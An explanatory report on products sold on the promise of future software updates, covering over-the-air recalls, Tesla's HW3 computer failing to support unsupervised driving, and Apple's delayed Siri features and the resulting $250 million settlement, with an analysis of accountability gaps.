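# Products sold on the promise of future software updates, and who answers when the updates fail

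## How products came to be sold before their software is finished

Cars, phones, household devices and AI models run on software that their makers can change after the customer has paid. Makers usually do this through over-the-air updates, which send new software to a product over a network, without a visit to a workshop or shop. BSI's *Over-the-air (OTA)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines "over-the-air" slightly more broadly, as any wireless transmission of information, but gives software and configuration updates as the common use. If an AI model runs on its maker's own servers, the company only has to replace the copy it hosts, and customers get the new version at their next request.

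Phone makers took up the practice before carmakers did, and much of the early appeal of updates for cars lay in handling recalls. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019), a survey of the technology, cites a count of 189 recalls in five years caused by software bugs alone, affecting more than 13 million vehicles. Honda had recalled 350,000 of them over a glitch in the parking-brake software. Over-the-air updates save the trip to the dealer, but the survey goes a little far in concluding that they could have avoided all these recalls. The faults would still have existed, and a recall can itself take the form of an update, which Raviv (2025), in *Over-the-Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers*, describes as a new kind of recall. Envorso's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026), a trade tracker, dates the first widely recognised case to 2014, when Tesla used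 an update to address voltage fluctuations that could lead to fires.

Vehicle makers now routinely remedy recalls with over-the-air updates. According to *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, recalls remedied wholly or partly this way covered about 6.8 million vehicles in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2025, or roughly 15% of the 29.3 million vehicles under recall in 2025. Makers and officials like the method because many owners never bring a recalled car in. In NHTSA's data, the average completion rate for vehicle recalls begun in 2024 was 73.4%.

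Being able to fix software cheaply after the sale gives companies an incentive to ship it less finished, although none of these figures prove that they do so for this reason. When a correction meant posting a disc or booking a million workshop visits, a maker had a strong reason to finish before the sale. Once corrections cost little, a maker can leave work until afterwards without much expense, and can even use the unfinished part as a selling point.

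### What an update can do

A software update can repair a fault, as Tesla's did in 2014, or close a security hole. It can also add a function. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, wrote that manufacturers intended to add new functions, including driver assistance, to cars already registered. An update can also remove a function, as when an app that ran on a phone last week no longer opens. Or it can change how existing functions behave, so that a car brakes later than it did or a chatbot refuses a request it used to answer.

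Official accounts of software updates tend to emphasise maintenance. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* lists continued regulatory compliance, cybersecurity and safety as the purposes of vehicle updates, but not new functions. Owners, however, often receive security fixes and design changes in a single update, and cannot install the fixes without the changes. The European Union addressed this in its Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products that contain software. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, state that manufacturers should provide security updates separately from functionality updates "where technically feasible". They also state that consumer products should install security updates automatically, with an easy way for users to turn this off.

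Consumer law has begun to make similar distinctions. Since 27 September 2026, the Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition) Regulations 2026* (2026), which implement an EU directive, have prohibited traders from withholding the fact that an update will make a product work worse, and from presenting an update as necessary when it only enhances features. TLT's *The EU's empowering consumers for the Green Transition Directive*, a law firm's guide, gives a slower smartphone, a weaker battery and affected apps as examples of the harm an update can do. Both prohibitions concern what the trader tells the customer, so a trader who announces that the next update will slow the phone does not break either of them.

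### Driver assistance and unsupervised driving

Driving itself is probably the most consequential function that makers promise to add. The industry classifies driving automation on a scale published by the engineering body SAE, which runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full automation. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an educational handout, traces the scale to 2014. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must supervise at all times. PAVE explains that this human is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands not steering, and NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes the driver at this level as "fully responsible". At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must stay available to take over on request. Unsupervised driving, with no human required to watch or take over, starts at Level 4, where the system needs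 no human driver within a limited service area. A Level 5 system needs none on any road or in any conditions.

Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that the levels describe features in vehicles rather than the vehicles, a distinction that sales language tends to blur. A carmaker can sell a car with a Level 2 feature today and promise a Level 4 feature for the same car later. The step between the two is larger than the numbers suggest. A Level 2 system can make a bad mistake every few hundred miles and still be useful because the driver catches it, but an unsupervised system has to handle the same situation without help. Steady improvement in the assisted feature is therefore rather weak evidence of when, or whether, the unsupervised one will arrive. In the meantime, a buyer who paid for the unsupervised feature still has to act as the driver.

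### Four kinds of promise

The firmest promise a seller can make is to deliver a named function by a set date. Elon Musk made this kind of promise when he claimed that Tesla would reach Level 5 autonomy by a stated time, and the company later had to backtrack, according to The Robot Report. Buyers can at least see whether such a promise has been kept when the date arrives.

Sellers can also name a function without giving a date. A customer told that hands-free motorway driving "will arrive in a future update" knows what to expect but has no date after which the seller is late. A chief executive may give a date in public remarks that the order form leaves out, which leaves room for argument about what the company promised.

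A promise to add or restore a safety function differs from other promised updates because the buyer is exposed to the danger while waiting. For example, according to Envorso's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*, all 27,816 Polestar 2 electric cars were recalled three times over their rear-view camera software, with the September 2025 recall replacing the two earlier ones. In February 2026, NHTSA still listed that recall as having no available remedy. Owners who had already had their cars repaired, perhaps twice, were still reversing with cameras that might fail.

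The vaguest promise is that the speaker, the car or the AI subscription will "keep getting better". It is hard to say what would break this promise, since even correcting a single typing error is a small improvement. The Irish regulations require traders to state the minimum period for which the producer will supply software updates, if the producer has given them that information, but this requirement doesn't cover what the updates will contain.

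### Late software and impossible software

A buyer in the shop cannot tell whether a promised function is merely late or impossible on the hardware sold. In some products, the chips, memory and sensors are good enough and only the software is late, as with Apple's delayed Siri, which did not yet work reliably enough. In other products, the promised function exceeds the hardware ceiling, the most that any program can achieve on those parts. Tesla's HW3, a driving computer from 2019, is the best-known example.

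Buyers see the same advertisement and pay the same price whether the promised software is late or the product's hardware cannot run it. They cannot quickly tell which is true, since a month without the function is consistent with both. Buyers can reasonably wait for late software, perhaps with some compensation for the delay, but if the product's parts are inadequate, they need either a retrofit, meaning the physical replacement of those parts, or a refund.

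Sometimes the maker knows that a product's hardware can't run a promised function, and then the promise is false. But when nobody has built the function yet, engineers may have no reliable way to tell how much computing power the finished software will need. They estimate, and the seller presents the estimate to customers as a specification. In other cases, engineers fit a smaller version of the software onto the old hardware, and the parties dispute whether that is the function the customer bought.

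EU lawmakers treat hardware limits as a normal part of a phone's life. Under the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, when a phone cannot run the newest version of its operating system, the maker should keep supplying security updates for the latest version it can run. The owner of an ageing phone keeps getting security updates but has no claim under that provision to the new functions, so the provision only partly helps someone who bought the phone for those functions.

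### The accountability gap

When promised software fails to arrive, or arrives and does damage, someone bears the loss. There is an accountability gap when a person bears such a loss, or the risk of one, and no one has to answer for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how computing produces such situations in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), when most software still came in a box. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper about civilian harm from military teams of humans and AI, uses the term "accountability gaps" for the problem she identified.

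Nissenbaum took her idea of blame from a fellow philosopher, Joel Feinberg, who held that people are to blame for a harm when they caused it and were at fault in doing so. They are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. Being liable is different because it means having to compensate the victim, and a company can explain what happened without paying compensation, or pay without explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often treat responsibility and liability as the same thing.

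*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues including Nissenbaum, adds an idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens. On this view, accountability requires a forum, meaning a person or body entitled to demand an explanation, judge it and perhaps impose a sanction. It also requires settling who answers, for what, to whom and in which circumstances. With promised software, some of these questions often have no clear answer. A promise without a date has no deadline to miss, so it is unclear what the maker should answer for, and a disappointed but uninjured buyer may find no forum that considers the loss worth pursuing.

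Nissenbaum's 1996 essay analyzes how blame gets lost and names four barriers to accountability. Neither that essay nor its successor measures how often blame gets lost. All four barriers still apply to a product that its maker controls after the sale, though that control weakens them in some respects.

The problem of "many hands" is the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people contributed. Even inside one company, nobody makes all the decisions, separate groups write separate modules, the result depends on other firms' software, and a failure may lie in the code, the machine or the connection between them. Updates spread these contributions over time. The managers who advertised a function may have left before the engineers give up on it, and the version that caused an accident may not be the version the customer bought. If only the maker can release updates, however, it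 can also record which version ran on which product on which day. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through ready-made AI components as a technical problem that people can address, and tracing it through updated products ought to be easier still, but the injured person does not have the maker's records.

The barrier of "bugs" is the habit of treating software errors as a natural hazard for which nobody is at fault. The prospect of a later update makes this excuse easier to accept, because a known error can be scheduled for repair. But the repair is also software and can fail too. Envorso reports that Volvo had completed 92.56% of a recall of 413,151 vehicles for camera software when a second recall replaced it, and every repaired car needed another dealer visit. Cooper and colleagues also observe that the line between an inevitable bug and a negligent one moves as tools improve. By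 that reasoning, over-the-air updates should raise the standard, since a maker that could have corrected a dangerous fault within days has a poor excuse for leaving it a year. Machine learning, however, makes errors easier to excuse. If developers have announced that a tumour detector is 94% accurate, they can describe each missed tumour as expected performance for which no one is at fault.

Nissenbaum's third barrier is the computer as scapegoat. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part in the death but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues describe a variant in which the company blames the user for misusing a system whose design or expected use was unclear, and cite accidents with Tesla's Autopilot as an example. Updates make this variant more troubling. A driver learns over months when to trust a Level 2 system. The company can make part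 of that knowledge wrong with an overnight update, yet the driver remains fully responsible for the car.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for what the products do, typically in terms that the customer accepts with a click. A company that can rewrite its product every week cannot argue, as a seller could in 1996, that it no longer controlled the program once the customer had taken the box home. The same property rights also affect buyers before anything goes wrong. Cooper and colleagues point out that firms cite trade secrecy to refuse independent audits. Without some inspection of that kind, an outsider has little chance of finding out whether a promised function is late or impossible.

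## When the hardware cannot run the promised software

In April 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, acknowledged that cars with the HW3 computer cannot run unsupervised driving, which their owners had been waiting for. Tesla had first told buyers nearly ten years earlier that their cars had all the hardware they would need. Enough of the engineering is public to check parts of the explanation.

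### From the 2016 claim to the 2026 admission

In October 2016 Tesla announced that "all Tesla cars being produced now have full self-driving hardware" (quoted by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, 2026). The company sold Full Self-Driving (FSD), a software package that cost up to $15,000, on that basis. Buyers got driver assistance and the promise that later software would make supervision unnecessary.

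Tesla's 2016 cars did not have HW3, a computer with a Tesla-designed chip that the company introduced in April 2019. According to 刘's *数百万辆特斯拉HW3也可以用上FSD V14了，中国车型是否同步升级？* (2026), an article in a Chinese business daily, Musk presented HW3 as the core hardware for unsupervised driving. Tesla had made the same claim for the 2016 computer, and by bringing out a new one for this purpose, it more or less conceded that the old one had not been good enough.

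In early 2020 Tesla promised free HW3 computers to owners in China whose new Model 3 cars contained the older HW2.5 computer, although the cars' official documents listed HW3. In the United States, according to Electrek, a judge made Tesla pay for an HW3 computer for an owner whose car had HW2.5 and who wanted a monthly FSD subscription.

HW4 followed HW3 in 2023. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) says HW3 was installed from early 2019 to early 2023, but WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026), a German news report, says Tesla's factory near Berlin kept installing it until spring 2024. Some European buyers therefore got the older computer about a year after HW4 appeared.

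At first this made little difference to what the cars could do. Autoevolution reported in 2024 that HW4 was three to eight times as powerful as HW3 but still ran HW3's software in an emulation mode. HW3 owners fell behind once Tesla wrote software for HW4. Their cars received version 12.6.4 in February 2025 and then no major update for more than a year, while HW4 cars received versions 13 and 14.

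Tesla retreated from the claim in stages. EVDANCES, the blog of an electric-car accessories company, reports that Musk kept reassuring HW3 owners after 2023 and conceded in October 2024 that there was "some chance" the computer would fall short. In its shareholder letter for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla changed its wording about all cars having self-driving hardware.

On Tesla's earnings call of 22 April 2026, a shareholder asked how HW3 cars would reach unsupervised driving. According to Alvarez's *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (2026), Musk answered that HW3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD", and added that "we did think at one point it would have that". Earlier in the call he had described Tesla's cars as "all autonomy-ready", presumably meaning the ones then on sale.

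### Why memory bandwidth limits a driving network

Musk blamed HW3's memory bandwidth, which he said is only one eighth of HW4's. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its calculating circuits.

A neural network consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training. To process a camera image, the computer multiplies the image data by these weights in a long series of steps. The weights of a large network do not fit in the small, fast memory on the processor, so they are stored in separate memory chips and the processor has to fetch them again for every image. If fetching is slow, the calculating circuits sit idle, and making them faster would not help.

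Data centres can get round this by fetching a set of weights once and applying it to many customers' requests at the same time. A car cannot do the same, because it has a single scene to process and must react to it within a fraction of a second.

A rough calculation shows how tight the limit is. If the computer reads all the weights once per image, the largest network it can run is the bandwidth divided by the number of images per second. 刘 puts HW3's bandwidth at about 48 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and HW4's at about 384. Assume 36 images a second, which is a plausible rate for a driving system but not a figure from Tesla:

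- HW3: 48 ÷ 36 ≈ 1.3 GB of weights
- HW4: 384 ÷ 36 ≈ 10.7 GB of weights

At one byte per weight, that means about 1.3 billion weights compared with 10.7 billion. Both are upper limits, because camera data and intermediate results travel over the same connection.

HW3's allowance also depends on the kind of network. Musk singled out the autoregressive transformer, the design behind most language models, which produces its output in steps and feeds the output of each step into the next. Each step can require another pass through the weights. If a driving network needed five passes per image, the allowance would fall from 1.3 GB to less than 0.3 GB.

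Published accounts disagree on the absolute bandwidth figures. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), a Chinese technology report, gives 68 GB/s per chip for HW3, the number Tesla published in 2019, and 224 GB/s for HW4. Each computer has two chips, but doubling these figures does not produce 48 or 384 either. The table assumes 36 images a second for each figure, including a lower one for HW3 that emerged in December 2026.

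| Computer | Source of the figure | Bandwidth | Weights readable 36 times a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HW3 | 刘 | 48 GB/s | 1.3 GB |
| HW4 | 刘 | 384 GB/s | 10.7 GB |
| HW3, per chip | Tesla in 2019, via IT之家 | 68 GB/s | 1.9 GB |
| HW3, per chip | Estimate after Musk's December remarks | 28 GB/s | 0.8 GB |
| HW4, per chip | IT之家 | 224 GB/s | 6.2 GB |

The one-to-eight ratio is better supported than any of the absolute figures, because Musk gave it in both April and December.

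Bandwidth alone does not prove that software could never drive an HW3 car unsupervised. Engineers can store each weight in fewer bits, use only part of the network for a given image, or process fewer images. Musk's estimates of hardware limits have also been unreliable. According to 东方财富网's *FSD入华、与SpaceX合并进展、机器人量产，马斯克在股东大会回应一切* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's December shareholder meeting, Musk said that HW4's software had become about ten times as efficient since early 2025. He had repeatedly thought HW4 was close to its limit before engineers found further improvements.

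A hardware ceiling is therefore partly an estimate of how good the best future software will be. In HW3's case the estimate deserves some trust, because Tesla knows the computer better than anyone and had a lot to lose by admitting the problem. (It also has newer cars to sell, which pulls slightly the other way.)

### The fault Musk described in December

Tesla's published bandwidth figures of 68 and 224 GB/s differ by a factor of about three, not eight. Musk explained the discrepancy at the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, when a car owner asked about HW3's low bandwidth. According to IT之家, he said that Tesla had designed for a threefold gap and ended up with an eightfold one. He blamed a design licensed from another company for the chip's network controller, presumably the part that routes data within the chip, and said it was like a hardware defect. He did not name the supplier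 or say when Tesla had found the problem.

The evidence for this is thin. It is a spoken answer to a shareholder, which WinFuture relays from Electrek's report, and neither WinFuture nor IT之家 cites a measurement or a technical document. Electrek calculated the 28 GB/s figure as one eighth of 224 GB/s. If it is right, HW3 ran at about 40% of the bandwidth Tesla had published.

Still, the account fits the numbers. If it is correct, Tesla must have known the effective bandwidth by April, when Musk was already using the ratio of one to eight. That was more than seven months before he mentioned a fault. IT之家 notes that until December, Tesla had attributed HW3's shortcomings to self-driving needing more computing power than expected.

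Both explanations can be true. On the assumptions used above, a chip without the fault could have read 1.9 GB of weights per image instead of 0.8 GB, a large improvement but still less than a third of what HW4 can read. Nobody has shown that this would have been enough for unsupervised driving. Musk also said in April that Tesla would have to replace the cameras, which a fault in the chip does not explain.

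### What FSD v14 Lite delivered

While HW3 owners waited for a decision about their hardware, Tesla made them a smaller version of its newer software, called FSD v14 Lite. It began releasing this version on 29 June 2026 to owners in its early-access programme, and to others over the following weeks.

Tesla made the Lite version by distillation, which means training a small network to imitate a large one. Engineers first train the large network, the teacher, for a computer that can run it. They then feed the same driving scenes to the small network, the student, and adjust its weights until its outputs are close to the teacher's. This usually works better than training the small network from recordings alone, because the teacher's output contains more information. For example, a recording shows only that a human driver slowed down, while the teacher might rate slowing down at 70% and changing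 lanes at 30%, and the student can learn from both numbers.

According to 刘, the update gave HW3 cars automatic parking, pulling out of parking spaces and reversing, all previously available only on HW4. It also improved route decisions, merging and junction handling, reduced harsh braking and jerky steering, and let owners choose a driving style. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, had told investors in April that HW3 cars would have basically all the features of version 14 on HW4. Judging by its listed features, the update came fairly close to that.

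It did not bring unsupervised driving, and distillation was unlikely to do so. A student network has far fewer weights than its teacher, so it cannot reproduce everything the teacher does. It probably falls short most in unusual situations, which make up little of the training data. A student can therefore match its teacher on nearly every ordinary journey and still be unfit to drive without supervision.

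Owners in China did not know whether they would get even this much. When 刘 asked, Tesla's customer service said its driver-assistance software was suited only to some HW4 cars. Tesla sold more than 950,000 cars in China from 2019 to 2022. The newspaper roughly estimates that these make up almost 30% of all HW3 cars.

### What a retrofit would take

On the April call Musk proposed that customers who had bought FSD could either trade in their cars at a discount for ones with HW4 or have Tesla upgrade their existing cars. The upgrade would require replacing both the computer and the cameras. Musk said this would be extremely slow at ordinary service centres, so Tesla would have to set up small factories in major cities. He expected that converting every HW3 car would eventually make sense, because converted cars could join Tesla's robotaxi fleet.

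Electrek has reported that Tesla's HW4 computer does not fit in older cars and that the company would have to design a new computer to upgrade them. New cameras may need different connectors or wiring behind the car's trim, and a technician then has to calibrate them and check that the other systems still work. This work is ordinary but manual, and Tesla did not design the cars for it.

The scale depends on who qualifies. Morgan Stanley's analysts, whom 刘 cites, put the number of HW3 cars at about 3.5 million in April 2026, and the December reports say about 4 million. Only around 300,000 of those owners bought FSD, according to an estimate in WinFuture. Tesla has not published a cost per car. Assume, purely for illustration, $1,500 for parts and labour and four hours of work:

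| Cars converted | Cost | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 (FSD buyers) | $450 million | 1.2 million hours |
| 3.5 million | $5.3 billion | 14 million hours |
| 4 million | $6 billion | 16 million hours |

Converting only the FSD buyers' cars would be a large but manageable programme. Sixteen million hours is a year's work for about 8,000 people, and $6 billion is roughly a quarter of the $25 billion or more that Tesla planned to invest in 2026. Tesla's German factory built a record 61,000 cars in the first quarter of 2026. At that pace, converting the FSD buyers' cars would take more than a year, and converting 4 million cars would take about 16 years. Converting a car takes much less work than building one, so small factories could go faster, but Tesla would need many of them.

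The true number would be lower, since some owners never bring a car in, even for free recall repairs. Owners also scrap cars, and the oldest HW3 cars were seven years old in 2026. Each year of delay therefore makes a retrofit cheaper for Tesla. This gives the company an incentive to wait, though there is no evidence that it has waited for this reason.

Limiting the programme to FSD buyers is convenient for Tesla but hard to reconcile with its 2016 claim, which covered every car the company was making. Someone who bought an HW3 car without FSD, intending to add it once it worked, relied on the same claim. The HW2.5 owner who won in court had wanted only a monthly subscription to FSD.

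### From retrofit to discount

In the months after April, the retrofit began to look less likely. After the July earnings call, Electrek noted that AI5, Tesla's next chip and a possible basis for an HW3 upgrade, was not yet in production and would go first into Optimus, the company's humanoid robot. WinFuture later relayed a report that Tesla had cancelled AI4.5, an intermediate chip, because it had memory bandwidth problems of its own. AI4.5 had seemed the most likely candidate for a retrofit. AI5 and its successor AI6 reportedly draw so much power that they could shorten a car's range.

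Before Tesla's October earnings call, shareholders submitted questions for management and voted on them. The fifth-ranked question, backed by 652,900 shares, was when HW3 owners would know whether they could upgrade their hardware for free and when Tesla would present a clear plan. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the head of investor relations read out nine questions, including some that ranked lower, but left this one out. No analyst on the call raised it either.

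At the December meeting, a shareholder asked Musk whether owners who had bought FSD for an HW3 car could exchange the car at a discount for an HW4 model and transfer their FSD to it. Musk said yes. 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that Musk gave no amount, starting date or conditions, and that there was no news of the small factories.

The offer's value is unknown until Tesla sets terms. A transfer saves owners from paying for FSD twice, but only if they buy another Tesla, and a small discount could cost the company less than its profit on the new car. Owners who want to keep their present car get nothing, and neither do those who never bought FSD. The trade-in was one of two options in April, but by December it was the only one Musk confirmed.

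The new car does not come with unsupervised driving either. Version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began sending to HW4 cars on 21 November, still requires supervision. In April Musk had guessed that customers would get the unsupervised version in the fourth quarter of 2026, and in October Elluswamy moved that to around the second quarter of 2027. Musk told the December meeting that he was about 99% confident it would work worldwide in 2027, regulators permitting. He also expected new cars to move to AI6 or AI7 within a few years, but did not promise that Tesla would convert existing ones. An owner who accepts the exchange gets much better hardware but must still wait for a promised capability, and so far only Tesla's forecasts support the view that HW4 is enough for it.

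### What Tesla could have known

Tesla's best defence is that it made an honest forecast that turned out wrong. In 2016 nobody had built software that could drive an ordinary car anywhere without supervision, so nobody could measure how much computing power it needed. Google researchers did not publish the transformer until 2017. Driving systems then relied mainly on convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image and so need much less memory bandwidth for each calculation. An engineer sizing a computer for those networks could reasonably have put calculating speed ahead of memory bandwidth. Tesla also paid to design its own chip, which suggests that it took the goal seriously. Musk's remark that "we did think at one point" HW3 would be enough is consistent with this defence.

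This defence does not fit the wording of Tesla's claim. Tesla told buyers as a fact that the cars had full self-driving hardware, but if nobody could know how much computing the software would need, Tesla could not know that the cars had enough. It could have said that it expected the hardware to be sufficient and promised a free retrofit if it was wrong. The company would then have carried the risk, instead of buyers who did not know about it.

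The defence also gets weaker with each year of sales. By 2019 Tesla had replaced one computer that it had called sufficient, so it had direct evidence that its estimates could be too low. By 2023 it was fitting a much more powerful successor to HW3. Companies improve their chips anyway, so this does not prove that HW3 was inadequate, but it was a good moment to tell customers how uncertain the matter was. After October 2024, when Musk reportedly admitted to some doubt, an unqualified claim that HW3 was sufficient was no longer an honest statement of what the company believed. Tesla long maintained in disputes with customers that FSD was still evolving and that every car already had the hardware for it. Electrek (2026) argues that the April admission destroyed this position, which owners are now challenging in lawsuits.

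The controller fault could matter more than any of these dates. Engineers have to forecast how much computing a future program will need, but they can measure the bandwidth of a finished chip on a test bench. They normally do so when they adapt software to a chip, and a shortfall of 60% would be hard to overlook for long. Tesla's engineers may have seen the low figure early, taken it for a quirk they could work around, and never told the people who wrote the advertising. But if the company knew of the shortfall while it was still selling HW3 cars, it was withholding a fact about the product, and the difficulty of predicting software would not excuse that.

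## Phones and AI devices advertised with features that were not ready

Apple sold iPhones by advertising a better version of Siri, the phone's voice assistant, which arrived about two years after the phones did. The phones turned out to be able to run it, whereas Tesla's HW3 cars could not run the software their owners were waiting for.

### The demonstration and the advertisements

Apple presented the new Siri at its developer conference on 10 June 2024, as part of a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. It would use the messages, emails and calendar stored on the phone, understand what was on the screen, and take actions in apps. In the demonstration, an Apple employee asked when her mother's flight would land. Siri found the flight in her correspondence and checked it against live tracking data.

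The iPhone 16 went on sale that September without any of this. Apple advertised the new Siri anyway, including in a video with the actor Bella Ramsey. The functions mattered to customers: Clarkson, Hart, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval*, cite a Morgan Stanley survey in which an upgraded Siri was the Apple Intelligence feature that prospective iPhone buyers wanted most. (Clarkson and colleagues are the lawyers who later represented the buyers.)

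In March 2025 Apple announced a delay to the Siri features and said it expected to release them "in the coming year", according to The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m*. It also withdrew the advertisements. They had been running for several months by then, according to a report that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*.

The buyers alleged that Apple had shown a fully working assistant that did not exist. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in interviews in June 2025 that the demonstration had used real software, but that the software failed too often to release and Apple had started again with a different design. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a demonstration has to work only once, on a prepared phone. On millions of phones, a released assistant has to understand the question, find the right email among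 thousands, extract the flight number and look it up. If each step works 95% of the time, the whole request works only about 81% of the time.

### The finding on "available now"

In April 2025 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own review body, recommended that Apple change or drop its claim that Apple Intelligence was "available now". According to Clarkson and colleagues, the division found that the phrase conveyed that the updated Siri was available at launch, when it was not. Apple disagreed with some of the findings but agreed to follow the recommendations.

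The division cannot fine a company or order it to compensate anyone, and Apple had already withdrawn the Siri advertisements, so the decision did little directly for people who had bought a phone. But it was relevant to Apple's main defence, which was that it had disclosed from the outset that the features would arrive over time. The division in effect concluded that a customer could reasonably believe the opposite after reading Apple's page.

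### What the buyers said they had lost

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in federal court in California on 19 March 2025, and the court later combined seven similar cases with his. *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, calls Landsheft v. Apple "a case about timing".

The phones worked, so the buyers' loss was hard to measure. Their lawyers argued that the advertising had let Apple charge more, and hired a survey expert, Steven Gaskin, to estimate how much more. He used conjoint analysis, in which respondents choose repeatedly between products that differ in features and price, and the analyst works out from their choices how much of the price each feature accounts for. Gaskin compared iPhones with "Basic Siri" and iPhones with "an AI Enhanced Siri", and put the difference at 5.5% of the price. That is $61.06 per phone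 on an average price of about $1,110, or $2.26 billion across the 37,078,131 phones in the case.

No jury tested this estimate, and I expect it is somewhat high for the typical buyer. The survey compared a phone with the new Siri to one without it, but most buyers were going to get the new Siri late. If someone keeps a phone for four years and the new Siri arrives after two, the simplest adjustment halves the loss to about $30. Someone who replaced the phone after 18 months, before the new Siri arrived, lost the full amount.

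Apple also argued, with some precedent, that delivering the features would eliminate the damages altogether. In Waller v. Hewlett-Packard (2013), a judge refused to let buyers sue as a class because, after a software update, they had "just what they paid for". Clarkson and colleagues gave this risk as a reason to settle. Apple's argument is a weak account of what buyers lose because it ignores the two years they spent waiting. It would also let a seller advertise a function early, collect the higher price and owe nothing as long as the software eventually arrived.

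In its defence, Apple also pointed out that it had delivered more than 20 Apple Intelligence features and that people buy new iPhones for many reasons unrelated to Siri. The second point is true of many buyers, but a seller can charge every buyer more if enough of them want the feature.

### What the settlement pays

The two sides reached an agreement in principle in December 2025 and signed it on 5 May 2026. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Apple pays $250 million and admits no wrongdoing. The agreement covers about 36 million people in the United States who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. The payment for each valid claim starts at $25 per phone, but falls if many people claim and rises to as much as $95 if few do.

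Judge Noël Wise of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026, though some headlines that month described it simply as approved. The *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) allowed the administrator to notify buyers and collect claims, but it forbids paying claims before final approval. It is not a finding that Apple did anything wrong.

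The order gives the final hearing date as 29 September 2027. But Lake (2026), in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, and PhoneArena's *Certain iPhone users should receive an important letter next month* both give 24 February 2027, which is probably the current hearing date. Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to claim, object or opt out, and the hearing must be at least 60 days after that. If Judge Wise approves the settlement in February and nobody appeals, buyers could expect payment by about the end of May.

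The $250 million comes to $6.74 per phone if divided equally among all the phones. After deducting up to $70 million in lawyers' fees, $5.4 million for administration, $600,000 in expenses and $130,000 for the named plaintiffs, about $174 million is left, or $4.69 per phone. Claimants get more than that because only people who file a claim share the money, and none of the unclaimed part goes back to Apple.

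| Phones claimed for | Share of eligible phones | Payment per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 37.1 million | 100% | $4.69 |
| 7.0 million | 19% | $25 |
| 2.8 million | 8% | $61 |
| 1.8 million or fewer | 5% or less | $95 (the maximum) |

In November, the buyers' lawyers told the court that claimants would likely receive at least $61 per phone, the full amount their experts estimated buyers had overpaid, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026). The lawyers made this forecast in their application for fees, where a high payment per claimant helps their case, and a late rush of claims could still prove it wrong. But past claim rates make the forecast plausible. In three earlier settlements with Apple listed by Clarkson and colleagues, between 2.6% and 3.6% of those eligible filed a claim. A rate that low would raise the payment here to $95 and leave money over, which would go to charity if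 the parties could not practicably distribute it to buyers. Judge Wise was told in July that this was unlikely, because the administrator planned an unusually thorough effort to reach buyers.

A payment of $61 would fully compensate the people who claim, by their own experts' estimate. It would also mean that claims had been filed for fewer than one in ten of the phones. Owners who don't claim get nothing, and they lose the right to sue over the same facts unless they opt out. Not all of them have a grievance, and the claim form requires buyers to confirm that they expected a new Siri feature when they bought the phone and did not receive it. Still, Apple pays only about 11% of the estimated overcharge, and buyers as a group bear the rest.

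Five of the original plaintiffs opposed the settlement because it pays everyone at the same rate, although some buyers' claims are worth much more than others'. Judge Wise disagreed because the new Siri has the same underlying value on every eligible phone. That is reasonable about the phones, but it ignores differences between the buyers. Someone who bought an iPhone in late March 2025, after Apple had announced the delay, has a much weaker complaint than someone who upgraded in September to get the new Siri.

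The fees will probably attract more criticism. By May the lawyers had recorded about 12,700 hours of work, which they valued at $11.9 million. An award of $70 million would be almost six times that value. Judge Wise will decide the amount at the final hearing.

The settlement also means that Apple will not have to explain itself at a public trial. The buyers' lawyers reviewed more than 14,000 internal documents about the development and marketing of the new Siri, but they will not present them in court. Two shareholder cases could still make some of this material public. In one, investors allege that Apple's statements about Siri inflated its share price until it admitted the delay. Apple had asked the court to dismiss that case, and its request was still pending in May 2026, according to The Next Web. In the other, shareholders are suing on the company's behalf.

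### What arrived in September 2026

Apple announced the new version, now called Siri AI, on 8 June 2026 and released it on 14 September with iOS 27, that year's iPhone operating system. The release came 27 months after the demonstration, and owners still had to join a waiting list, according to MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026). Holt (2026), in *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27*, adds that Apple was still working out problems for users in the European Union and China.

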